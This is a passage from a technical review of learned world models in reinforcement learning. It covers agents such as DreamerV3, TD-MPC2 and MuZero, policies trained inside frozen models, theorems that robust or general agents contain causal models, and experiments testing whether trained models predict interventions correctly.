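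Giving the image-based CartPole models the true velocities raised LRC at 10 steps from 29.6% to 80.8% for TD-MPC2 and from 96.7% to 99.6% for LeWorldModel, but lowered it from 63.8% to 37.9% for DreamerV3. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that DreamerV3's LRC may have fallen because its posterior received the velocities but its prior didn't, so the model had to predict without information its encoder had relied on. Better predictions barely changed the reward, even for TD-MPC2, whose LRC rose most.

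LeWorldModel can also fail when its input contains all the information it needs, if the form of that input makes the dynamics too hard to learn. The researchers replaced the pictures with a scrambled version of CartPole's true state, passing its five numbers through up to three layers of a fixed, invertible function, which loses no information. LeWorldModel could still solve the task after one layer of scrambling but not after two, and its LRC fell along with its reward.

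### New policies trained inside frozen models

If a world model is a good simulator, a new agent should be able to learn the task inside it. Lu and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with five agents that learn from imagined experience. They trained each agent on the Atari game Pong in the usual way, froze its final world model, and used the agent's learning method to train a new policy from scratch inside that model. They tested the original and new policies in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21.

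| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

DreamerV3's new policies also did worse in 23 of the 26 games of the Atari 100k benchmark, tied in two and did better in one. STORM's did worse in all 26. Some differences were small (DreamerV3's score in Breakout fell from 8.6 to 7.4), but others were large, such as the fall from 2,954 to 419 in Ms. Pacman. Several of STORM's new policies scored 0, including the one for Krull, where random play averages about 1,600. A policy that had learned to repeat a useless action might produce such a score. Each comparison uses only one training seed, so the results for single games are uncertain, but the overall pattern is too consistent to be explained by the choice of seed.

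When Lu and colleagues let an independently trained Pong player act inside the frozen models, the ball vanished, reversed direction for no reason or passed through paddles. Rollouts with the agents' original policies looked consistent, which suggests that each policy had learned to stay in situations its model predicted well.

The loss on the ball's pixels reduced the problem but did not solve it. For this experiment, Lu and colleagues trained each world model with three seeds on a fixed set of recorded games, then trained policies on the pictures the models generated. The extra loss raised DreamerV3's score from −19.2 to −13.4 and DIAMOND's from −9.6 to −1.0. TWISTER and Simulus improved by about 12 points each, while STORM stayed at −21. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the weight of the loss by comparing scores on the same test. DreamerV3 scored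 −21 when the weight was ten times larger or smaller.

The motor room shows how a model that worked well for an old policy can produce a worse new one. Suppose walking reduces the reward by 0.2, and an agent averages 0.4 per visit by walking only when it finds the lamp lit. It never lights the lamp by hand, so its data doesn't show that doing so leaves the door unchanged. If the model predicts an open door whenever the lamp is lit, a new policy trained inside it will learn to light the lamp and walk every time. The model predicts an average reward of 0.8 per visit for this policy, but in the real room it averages only $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$.

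### How agents succeed with inaccurate models

One explanation is that the policy and value networks make up for the model's errors. TD-MPC2 normally plans only three steps ahead and uses its value network to estimate the rewards after that. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed its policy, reward and value networks and planned with the dynamics model alone, choosing actions whose predicted outcomes came closest to a goal state. To swing up a pole, the agent then had to plan at least 20 to 50 steps ahead. With models trained on the true state, it matched the normal agent, with rewards of about 900. With models trained on images, it reached only about 550 in Pendulum and 400 in CartPole. In Reacher, where planning one step ahead is enough, both kinds of model did well. So the value network does compensate for the model's errors, mainly by letting the agent avoid the long rollouts in which the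 dynamics model fails.

A value network may also contain information about the dynamics. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, trained model-free agents to move Reacher's arm to any of four positions. They then looked for the dynamics that made each agent's value estimates most consistent with one another. The recovered dynamics were highly accurate, although the value estimates were not. Policies trained entirely in the recovered model did almost as well as possible on goals the agents had never been trained on, such as reaching a given speed.

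Letcher and colleagues found that, across networks of different sizes, higher rewards went with smaller errors in the recovered model (Spearman correlation of −0.98), which complicates the idea that performance and model quality are unrelated. An agent could therefore have an inaccurate dynamics model and still hold accurate information about the dynamics in its value network. However, they didn't test DreamerV3 or TD-MPC2, and their method works better on agents that learn several goals.

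Lu and colleagues offer a different explanation for agents such as DreamerV3. The world model may serve as a local source of training data, generating useful variations on recent experience while new real data keep correcting it. In the motor room, the model would learn from the first few failures that lighting the lamp by hand doesn't open the door. To test this explanation, they froze the world models partway through training while the policies kept learning. All runs lasted 1.5 times as long as normal training.

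| When the world model was frozen | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND | TWISTER | Simulus | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| Halfway through normal training | −19.0 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 20.5 | −7.2 |
| Three quarters of the way through | −21.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| At the end of normal training | −21.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |

DreamerV3's result fits the explanation well. After a normal amount of training its policy scores about −5.5, so continuing to practise inside a frozen model made it much worse. Hao and colleagues saw something similar after training their own world model, MoSim, on random movements and then freezing it. A policy for a simulated running robot improved at first, then collapsed as its movements became less like the training data. But freezing did no harm to Simulus, and the latest freeze harmed DIAMOND most, although one would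 expect the earliest to do the most harm. Constantly correcting the model seems to be essential for DreamerV3 in Pong and much less important for some other agents.

Alternatively, learning to predict may help mainly by shaping the network's representation. He et al. suggest this for MuZero, because planning with its model yields so little improvement. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) similarly reports that training language-model agents on mismatched prediction targets made their predictions much less accurate but preserved a substantial part of the improvement in their task performance. DreamerV3's dependence on its reconstruction loss also supports this explanation. But representation can't be the full explanation for DreamerV3, because its policy learns only from imagined rollouts and would learn nothing useful if those were badly wrong everywhere the policy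 went.

### Is local accuracy enough?

A model arguably needs to be accurate only in the situations the agent meets, and only as far ahead as the agent looks. The second point weakens the evidence from long rollouts. TD-MPC2 looks three steps ahead and DreamerV3 imagines 15. Because DreamerV3's returns blend in the critic's estimates along the way, the return for even the first step of a rollout depends on only about 11 imagined steps on average. LRC at 30 steps therefore measures accuracy further ahead than either agent looks. At 10 steps, DreamerV3 trained on CartPole pictures still had an LRC of 63.8%.

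There is also evidence that models are more accurate in the situations their agents encounter. Work by He and colleagues found this for MuZero, and Hao and colleagues compared two versions of DreamerV3's model on the running robot, one trained on DreamerV3's own experience and the other on random movements. When predicting 16 steps of random movement, the model trained on DreamerV3's experience had a squared error of 6.5, while the model trained on random movements had an error of 0.19. On movements by a skilled TD-MPC2 agent, their errors were 4.9 and 11.1, respectively. At 100 steps, however, the model trained on random movements was more accurate on the skilled agent's data too.

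Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested the reply by measuring LRC on episodes in which each agent followed its own policy. If the models were accurate where the agents go, LRC should have risen. It stayed the same or fell in every case except LeWorldModel on Reacher with pictures. This result is a serious problem for the reply, though the measure may exaggerate it. $R^2$ compares the error with how much the latent states vary, and they may vary less in a skilled agent's episodes, which may resemble one another more than random ones do. If the variance fell to a quarter and the error stayed the same, an LRC of 80% would drop to 20%.

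Local accuracy may well be enough for an agent that keeps the same task and environment and can keep correcting its model, but the Pong results show that it isn't enough for training a new policy inside a frozen model. It also leaves errors the agent can't notice. For example, if the agent never lights a lamp by hand, it can't discover that its model wrongly predicts what would happen if it did.

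## When must a successful agent have a causal model?

Since 2024, several theorems have shown that, under certain conditions, if an agent succeeds across enough changes or goals, its behaviour alone determines a correct model of the environment. These theorems build on the difference between observing a variable and setting it.

### Seeing a lit lamp and lighting it

In the motor room, the motor controls both the lamp and the door. With $m$ for the motor, $l$ for the lamp and $d$ for the door, the probabilities factor as

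$$P(m, l, d) = P(m)\,P(l \mid m)\,P(d \mid m)$$

Seeing the lamp lit is evidence that the motor is running. Lighting it by hand removes the factor $P(l \mid m)$, because the lamp no longer depends on the motor, and leaves the other two unchanged. With $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$, the standard notation for setting a variable from outside, the two cases are

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{open} \mid \text{lit}) &= \textstyle\sum_m P(\text{open} \mid m)\,P(m \mid \text{lit}) = 1\\
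P(\text{open} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{lit})) &= \textstyle\sum_m P(\text{open} \mid m)\,P(m) = 0.5
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 visits, and the agent always ends by walking to the door. On 500 visits it only looks at the lamp. It finds the lamp lit on 250 of these, and the door is open on all 250. On the other 500 visits it lights the lamp before looking, and the door is open on 250. A model that receives the actions can learn that the probability of an open door is 1 when the agent finds the lamp lit and 1/2 when the agent lights it. A model that receives only the current picture is trained on 750 visits with a lit lamp, 500 of them with an open door, so it learns 2/3, which is wrong in both cases. MuZero and DreamerV3 both feed past actions into the latent state, so they can avoid this mistake.

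With only the first 500 visits as data, "the lamp opens the door" and "the motor controls both" fit equally well, and more visits of the same kind won't show which is right.

An agent's actions are interventions, but a model can learn the wrong effects for them if it lacks information that the agent used to choose them. Suppose the agent lights the lamp only after seeing that it is dark. The door is then shut every time the agent lights the lamp, so a model that no longer has the earlier observation would learn that the probability of the door being open is 0 instead of 0.5. This is less of a concern when the policy and the model share a latent state, as in DreamerV3. It could matter for Dreamer 4, which learned from human players who may have acted on things they saw before the model's 9.6-second window.

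The agent can also intervene only on what it can reach. In a second possible wiring, the motor opens the door and a contact in the door frame lights the lamp. Under either wiring, an untouched lamp is lit exactly when the door is open, and lighting it by hand doesn't move the door. The agent can't touch the motor or hold the door, so it can't tell the two wirings apart by acting.

### Doing well when the environment changes

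The wiring matters if someone else interferes with the door. Suppose walking reduces the reward by 0.2, and a caretaker flips a coin on each visit to decide whether to fix the door open or shut. Under the original wiring, the lamp still follows the motor and gives no information about the door, so the agent should always walk, for an average reward of $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$. With the contact in the door frame, the lamp still shows whether the door is open, so the agent should walk only when the lamp is lit, for an average of 0.4. If an agent learns about the caretaker and makes the right choice, an onlooker can work out the wiring from that choice.

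Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, generalise this idea. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which is a graph with arrows from causes to effects and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility $U$. The theorem has three main assumptions:

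- The agent receives a description of the change, $\sigma$, and responds with a policy $\pi_\sigma$ that satisfies $\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta$ for every $\sigma$ in a large set $\Sigma$. Here $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the best policy after the change, and $\delta$ is the largest regret allowed.
- The decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the utility, other than through the choice itself. Richens and Everitt call such tasks unmediated.
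- No single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment's variables.

The set $\Sigma$ is very large. It contains every "local intervention", which changes a variable, observed or hidden, by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing the lamp on or reversing its state. It also contains all random mixtures of local interventions, and cases where the agent can no longer see some of its inputs.

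If $\delta = 0$, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables upstream of the utility. This holds in almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced, such as those where a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average. If $\delta$ is small but positive, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow linearly with $\delta$, and weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

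The proof finds the points at which the agent's choice switches. Suppose a researcher wants to recover $p = P(\text{open} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{lit}))$ from an agent that can walk, at a cost of 0.2, or leave for nothing. Under one change, someone lights the lamp and touches nothing else, so walking is worth $p - 0.2$. Under another, someone lights the lamp and holds the door shut, so walking is worth $-0.2$. If the first change happens with probability $q$ and the second otherwise, walking is worth

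$$q(p - 0.2) + (1-q)(-0.2) = qp - 0.2$$

The lamp is lit in both cases, so looking at it doesn't help. An optimal agent leaves when $q$ is below $0.2/p$ and walks when it is above. If the researcher raises $q$ and the agent switches at 0.4, then $p = 0.5$. An agent that acted as though the lamp opened the door would switch at 0.2. If a regret of 0.05 is allowed, the agent could switch anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, which only places $p$ between 0.4 and 0.67. Richens and Everitt repeat this for each variable, working backwards from the utility and holding the other variables fixed.

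*An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, a post written during an agent foundations fellowship, objects that real agents aren't told what has changed and have to find out through their senses. One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that assuming they are told is unnatural, but replied that adapting without a description of the change is strictly harder. An agent that can adapt without the description could also receive it and ignore it, so the theorem still applies.

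The reply is correct, but it makes the theorem's condition much harder to meet. In the example above, an agent that sees only a lit lamp must walk with the same probability whatever $q$ is. The best it can do is walk 60% of the time, which gives a regret of 0.12 at both $q = 0$ and $q = 1$. No agent in that position can meet a stricter bound, so the theorem does not apply to it unless it can gather evidence about the change.

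The second assumption excludes most of reinforcement learning, where actions usually affect what happens next. Richens and Everitt expected that it could be dropped. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved this in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* and extended the result to sequences of decisions in partially observed environments. Their method still relies on an agent that gives the optimal policy for each change.

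### Doing well at many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent pursuing many goals in an environment that stays the same also needs a model, though of a weaker kind. ICML published the paper as *General agents need world models*.

Their agent sees the whole state of a finite environment in which every state is reachable from every other and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, where $\delta$ is now a failure rate. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another, the agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

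$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent can handle goals with 101 subgoals, and 0.007 if it can handle 10,001. The bound is much weaker relative to $P$ for rare events. With 101 subgoals and $P = 0.001$, the error could be almost 0.005, so the agent may act as though the event never happens.

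Richens and colleagues extract the estimate by, in effect, having the agent bet on how often the door will be open. Suppose the agent has to light the lamp and walk to the door, as a single action, on ten visits. At the start, it presses one of two buttons. If it presses left, it succeeds if it finds the door open at most $r$ times, and if it presses right, it succeeds if it finds the door open more than $r$ times. If the true probability is 0.5, the chance of at most four open doors is 0.38, and the chance of at most five is 0.62. An optimal agent therefore presses right for $r = 4$ and left for $r = 5$, and we can infer from this switch that it acts on a probability of about one half. An agent that acted as though the lamp opened the door would press right for every $r$ up to 9.

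Richens and colleagues tried this on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's condition, but the recovered model still had a low average error. The error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

An agent that optimises only the next step doesn't need such a model. Suppose one button opens a door with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The agent only needs to know that the first button is better, which would also be true if the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.5. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for all such one-step goals, we can't infer useful bounds on any transition probability from its policy.

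Two extensions relax the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on every goal with a limit on average regret across the bets. When part of the state is hidden, Nayebi's result shows that the agent's memory has to separate histories that lead to clearly different predictions on the goals that test it, but the result no longer recovers the underlying transition probabilities. The memory need not keep distinctions that no goal tests, such as the wall colour in the original motor room.

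A policy that is optimal for a single reward reveals much less about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an observer who knows only that a certain deterministic policy is optimal in the environment. For $n$ states and $m$ actions, the observer learns exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits. With 4 states and 2 actions, that is 4 bits, one for each state, whereas specifying the transition probabilities takes 24 independent real numbers.

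### What transition probabilities leave open

The 2025 theorem recovers what each action leads to, which answers some causal questions. In the motor room, for example, it shows that lighting the lamp doesn't open the door. But the transition probabilities are the same whether the lamp is connected to the motor or to the door frame, so they can't be used to distinguish the two wirings.

This is because the lamp and the door take their new values in the same time step. The transition probabilities give only the joint distribution of the new lamp $l'$ and the new door $d'$, and for any current state and action this can be written either way round:

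$$P(l', d') = P(l')\,P(d' \mid l') = P(d')\,P(l' \mid d')$$

Neither form shows whether one variable causes the other or the motor causes both. An agent can plan perfectly for any goal in the unchanged room without knowing which is true, but it can't choose correctly once the caretaker starts fixing the door. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals.

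Nayebi points out that counterfactuals, or what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently, also remain unresolved. Suppose the agent lights the lamp and finds the door open. In the motor room, the door would have been open anyway. In another room, touching the switch might restart the motor at random, so the door would have been open only half the time. In both rooms, the door is open with probability 0.5 after either action, so transition probabilities can't distinguish the rooms.

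### When the agent has to find out what changed

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that receive no description of their environment. Suppose such an agent enters a room with blue walls and a lit lamp. It should walk if the door follows the motor, but not if the electrician has made the door follow red walls. The agent sees the same picture in both cases, so only a memory of earlier visits can help it tell them apart.

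Yamin and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Take two environments in which the agent reaches the same state but needs different actions, and let $g$ be the value it loses by choosing wrongly there. Let $\rho$ be the least probability with which a good agent reaches that state, $t$ the time at which it does so, and $\varepsilon$ the most value the agent loses overall. The distributions of its memory in the two environments, $M_1$ and $M_2$, must then differ by at least

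$$\mathrm{TV}(M_1, M_2) \ge 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\gamma^{t_1} g} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\gamma^{t_2} g}$$

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the agent always reaches the state, discounting is negligible, $g$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the distance is at least 0.8. This proves that the memory distinguishes the environments, but not that it contains a model of either. To show that it does contain one, Yamin and colleagues also assume that the memory is sufficient to predict the values of a family of goals that test single steps. One can then approximately decode the transition probabilities from the memory, as far as those goals test them.

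They tested these ideas in ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork, where the "up" and "down" actions are swapped in half of the episodes. The table shows how often each agent reached the correct end. It also shows how well a linear probe detected from the agent's internal state whether the actions were swapped, after the agent had tried one arm and returned to the fork. The last two columns compare a decoder's prediction of the next position at the fork with a guess that ignores memory.

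| Agent | Success | Probe accuracy | Decoder error | Error of the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| Last few steps | 88% | 97% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent, sees states | 75% | 97% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent, sees states and actions | 78% | 100% | 28% | 48% |

These results illustrate the theorem but don't test it directly. The theorem measures success against an agent that already knows whether the actions are swapped. A ForkWorld agent can't know this when it first reaches the fork, and the probes were at chance there. Whatever the agent does, it chooses wrongly at least half the time in one of the two versions, and so loses too much value for the theorem to apply. The bound applies only when the agent has had a chance to learn which environment it is in before the choice that matters.

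An agent that already has a causal model can handle an unknown change more directly. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) shows how to update a joint probability distribution over the hidden state and the possible changes. The paper takes the causal model as given, so it doesn't explain how an agent would acquire one.

### Do the theorems apply to MuZero and DreamerV3?

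Nobody has shown that MuZero or DreamerV3 can handle the range of changes or goals that the theorems require. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 from scratch for each task. The learning algorithms are general, but each trained agent mostly pursues one reward in one environment. When researchers tested MuZero on unfamiliar mazes, it scored far lower than it would have if trained on them.

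The methods for extracting a model also don't fit these agents. They change the goal or the description of the environment and observe how the policy responds, but MuZero and DreamerV3 take neither as an input. Dreamer 4 does take a task as an input, but obtaining items in Minecraft is very different from the repeated bets in the proof.

Even if an agent met the conditions, the theorems wouldn't show where in the agent the model is. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* makes this its second objection, arguing that "world model" is a misleading name for something an outside algorithm reconstructs from behaviour. The researcher chooses the variables for the reconstruction, and the agent may not use them. A lookup table listing the best button for every $r$ would pass the betting test perfectly without simulating any visits to the room. Richens and colleagues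 accept this limit in the 2025 paper, where they write that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Richens and colleagues still conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, because learning such an agent's policy means learning everything needed to simulate the environment. That follows if "model" means information, but not if it means a separate component that makes predictions. DreamerV3 acts without its prior, so its policy could respond correctly to a hand-lit lamp while its prior predicted the wrong door. Letcher and colleagues recovered accurate dynamics from the value estimates of model-free agents, which shows that an agent can have the information without a component designed to hold it. An agent that doesn't meet the theorems' conditions may still have a good model but plan badly with it. Richens and colleagues note that probes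 might find such a model when their own method can't.

Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to reveal a less complete causal model. Suppose the agent in the motor room can leave at once for a reward of 0.6, and walking carries no penalty. It should walk if it finds the lamp lit, since the door is certainly open, and leave if it lit the lamp before looking, since the expected reward for walking is then only 0.5. If DreamerV3 learned to do both, its policy would have to distinguish a lamp it found lit from one it lit itself. Its behaviour would still not show whether the lamp is wired to the motor or to the door frame.

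## Have trained world models learned causes or only regularities?

The theorems let researchers infer a model from an agent's behaviour, but nobody has shown that MuZero or DreamerV3 meets their conditions. A more direct test is to change a variable or a mechanism in a way that never happened during training, run the real environment with that change, and compare the outcome with the learned model's prediction.

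### Why ordinary test data can't decide

Suppose two networks have trained only on visits to the motor room in which nobody touched the lamp. One predicts an open door whenever the lamp is lit. The other does too, except that when someone has lit the lamp by hand, it gives a 0.5 probability that the door is open. Both are right on every visit in which nobody touches the lamp, so a million more such visits couldn't distinguish the two networks.

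On visits with a hand-lit lamp, the first network has an average squared error of 0.5 and the second 0.25. Even a perfect model couldn't do better than 0.25 here, because the motor runs at random, so an error is hard to interpret without knowing the best achievable score. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) includes such a baseline, a predictor that has access to the simulator's full state and averages the true dynamics over all random disturbances. Interventions also need a separate score. If only one test visit in 100 had a hand-lit lamp, the two networks' overall errors would be 0.005 and 0.0025, and both would look excellent. High latent rollout consistency in an unchanged environment doesn't show that a model has learned causes either.

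*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes a Pong policy that reached the maximum score by relying on the position of the opponent's paddle. Such a policy misses the ball if the opponent starts behaving differently. The policy had no world model, but a dynamics model trained on the same games could learn the same correlation.

A test is also more informative if it sets a variable and leaves the rules unchanged, for example by lighting the lamp or pushing a robot. If the electrician rewires the motor room instead, even a perfect causal model of the old wiring will mispredict the door. Failing after an unannounced change of mechanism therefore doesn't show that a model learned only regularities. Kim recommends tests with held-out actions, interventions on objects and delayed effects.

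Counterfactual questions are harder still. When the agent lights the lamp and finds the door open, the right answer is that the door would have been open anyway, but a model that uses only what the agent knew on entering would answer 0.5. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) writes the two answers as

$$
\begin{aligned}
p(Y \mid H, a') &= \textstyle\int p(Y \mid w, a')\,p(w \mid H)\,dw\\
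p(Y_{a'} \mid H, F) &= \textstyle\int p(Y \mid w, a')\,p(w \mid H, F)\,dw
\end{aligned}
$$

where $H$ is the history before the action, $a'$ the alternative action, $w$ the hidden state of the world and $F$ what really happened. Planning needs only the first line, so a model that can't compute the second may still be a good causal model for choosing actions.

### Tests on DreamerV3

Domberg and Schildbach came close to testing this directly in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025). They ran trained DreamerV3 agents and altered the environment partway through an episode. At every step the world model predicted the next 16 steps, and the researchers compared these predictions with what happened.

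With a simulated walking robot, the average error stayed at 2 or below until gravity increased by 50%. The robot then dropped to its knees, and the error rose every time it fell again. With a robot arm holding a ball, the error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0 when the elbow's gear ratio was tripled. The elbow's speed and the ball accounted for most of the increase. But the error had already peaked at about 1.5 earlier in the episode, while the arm was picking up the ball normally.

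Both of these changed a mechanism without warning, so a correct causal model would also have failed. In the simulation itself, the altered gear affected mainly the elbow and the ball, so any reasonably accurate model might make errors concentrated at the elbow. The pattern therefore doesn't establish that the model has a separate mechanism for each joint.

Pushing a robot is a better test because the laws of motion stay the same. When Domberg and Schildbach pushed a simulated quadcopter, the model's error rose from below 0.25 to above 0.5, then returned to normal once the quadcopter had rebalanced. They also pushed a simulated lunar lander whose model received only images. At first the model predicted that the lander would keep descending, then its predictions slowly came to match the real path again. Eventually the lander drifted so far to the right that it vanished from the predictions.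 The model could apparently predict ordinary motion after a push, but not in places that were rare in its training data. Domberg and Schildbach wanted to detect anomalies, so they had no reason to compare DreamerV3 with a causal model.

*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) tested agents on rules absent from training. The environment is a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1. The agent flips one cell per step, and a hidden rule then updates every cell based on its own value and the values of its two neighbours. The rule stays the same throughout an episode, and the goal is to turn every cell to 0. On 30 new rules, the success rate of a DreamerV3-style agent fell from 6.2% to 3.6%. The success rate of DQN, a model-free agent, fell by about as much, from 7.3% to 4.8%.

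An agent that understood how these rules work could do much better. Each rule has only eight entries, one for every pattern of three cells. A single update of a random 32-cell row usually reveals the whole rule, because even the patterns most often missing, 000 and 111, are each absent only about 7% of the time. Pan also tested a program that assigned a probability to each candidate rule and updated these probabilities after every step. It succeeded 27.3% of the time on the training rules and 20.2% on the new ones. This drop suggests that the new rules, 22 of which were chaotic out of 30, may simply have been harder. The DreamerV3-style agent's low score on the training rules suggests that it had learned little even about those.

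*Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) varied the mechanism in the training data instead. DreamerV3 models trained on videos of an undamped pendulum developed an internal quantity that behaved like energy, and their dynamics roughly conserved it while they received new observations. Models trained on a damped pendulum did not. This comparison was necessary because even untrained networks contain quantities that correlate strongly with energy. The quantity drifted in rollouts without observations, and correcting the drift improved the predictions of every model trained without damping. DreamerV3 had therefore learned something about conservation of energy, but its rollouts violated it. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would correctly predict the effects of a change it had never seen, such as a heavier pendulum.

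*ContactGaussian-WM* (2026) compared DreamerV3 with models with built-in physics on videos of falling and sliding objects. It reports that DreamerV3's predictions deteriorated catastrophically for new states and actions. None of these studies tested MuZero or TD-MPC2 with held-out interventions.

### Building causal structure in

If unstructured models struggle with new interventions, one remedy is to give each variable its own mechanism with only a few inputs. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested this on simulated systems of 10 or 20 variables with known causal graphs. Random actions set at most one variable at a time during training, but actions in the hardest test set two at once.

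The table gives results for the systems with 10 variables, and its errors are for predictions three steps ahead. The last column shows how often a planner using the model chose unsafe actions, scaled so that a planner that knows the true dynamics scores 0 and one that expects actions to have no effect scores 1.

| Model | Error, one variable set | Error, two variables set | Unsafe choices, two variables set |
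|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism per observed variable | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.18 |
| The same, with no penalty on extra links | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.27 |
| One mechanism per learned latent variable | 0.032 | 0.046 | 0.73 |
| Dreamer-style | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.48 |
| Dreamer-style, with corrected actions | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.36 |

The structured model did as well on the new combinations as on the familiar actions, and it recovered the true graph in every run with 10 variables. To make the "corrected" version of the Dreamer-style model, Madapathi had the model predict what would happen without any action, then overwrote the variables that the action sets. This closed about four fifths of the gap in prediction error and two fifths of the gap in safety. Much of the Dreamer-style model's trouble therefore came from how it processed actions, rather than from what it had learned about the system.

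The same causal design did worst when it had to learn its own variables. An action on the third observed variable was applied to the third latent variable, but nothing in training made the two correspond. This matters for DreamerV3 because, as *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) points out, its latent states need not have any explicit causal meaning, and drawing a causal graph over them wouldn't be enough to give them one.

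Madapathi's "Dreamer-style" model is a small recurrent network that received the variables directly, so its scores don't carry over to DreamerV3. The simulated systems also had exactly the form that the structured model assumes. An earlier version of the study claimed that causal structure made an agent 36 times safer. Madapathi withdrew the claim after finding that the model had learned an empty graph, and that passing the test required only knowing that setting a variable gives it the chosen value.

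*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) added a causal module to eight existing kinds of world model, none of them Dreamer or MuZero. The researchers changed an object's state in a simulator, such as its position or velocity, and had each model pick the true next picture from a set of candidates. In a simulation of three bodies attracting one another, the module raised average accuracy from 12.4% to 23.7%, and two of the models reached 41%. Across all four test environments, it improved accuracy in 21 of 32 cases and reduced it in 10.

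Most of the gain may have come from the new training procedure rather than the causal module. In a separate experiment on the three-body simulation, one model scored 11.5% without the module and 31.0% with it. When Ding and colleagues kept the new training procedure but bypassed the module, the model still scored 27.7%. The procedure also used the simulator's true state, which the original models never received. The same combination of model and module scored only 15.0% in the main comparison, so results for single models may be unreliable.

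A single causal graph can be too rigid, because causal links often depend on the situation. For example, pushing a door opens it only when it is unlocked. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns several graphs and a rule for choosing one based on the current state. The agent is rewarded for intervening where its estimates of the causal links are uncertain. In one simulated environment with noise added to two variables, its predictions were 63% accurate, against 31% for a plain network and 58% for an earlier causal method. The lead over the earlier method is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was 10 to 14 points. As it stands, the approach also wouldn't solve the electrician's rewiring, because the room looks the same before and after, and a rule that uses only the current state can't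 select the right graph.

Robot dynamics also appear to have few links that are always absent. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues calculated how each state variable affected every other in eight simulated robot tasks. In four of the tasks, every variable affected every other at some point. In the other four, only 5% to 19% of the possible links were always absent. Many links came and went, for example when a robotic finger touched or released an object. A plain network didn't reproduce this pattern, and training it on the true links barely changed its prediction error. But the test data came from the same kind of behaviour as the training data, so wrong links had little chance to increase that error.

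Some studies of "causal" world models measure only how well an agent performs. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) represents a scene as separate objects and uses "causality" to mean dependence between parts of the network, not causal inference. Its agent averaged 11.9 across eight navigation tasks, against 10.2 for DreamerV3 and 3.7 for TD-MPC2, though DreamerV3 scored higher on one of the simpler tasks, 19.1 to 13.6. Most of the improvement came from the policy and value networks, and the object-based world model alone added little. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is expert play, *CausalDreamer* (2026) reports a planning score of 0.199 on tasks absent from training, up from 0.175 before causal fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.167 on the first ten seeds. These results show that the designs can be useful,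 but they do not show that the models predict interventions correctly.

### Is varied data enough?

An unstructured model can learn the right effects of actions from data alone under conditions that Madapathi gives. The model must receive the action and the full state, nothing hidden may influence both the action and the outcome, and the data must cover the relevant actions and states.

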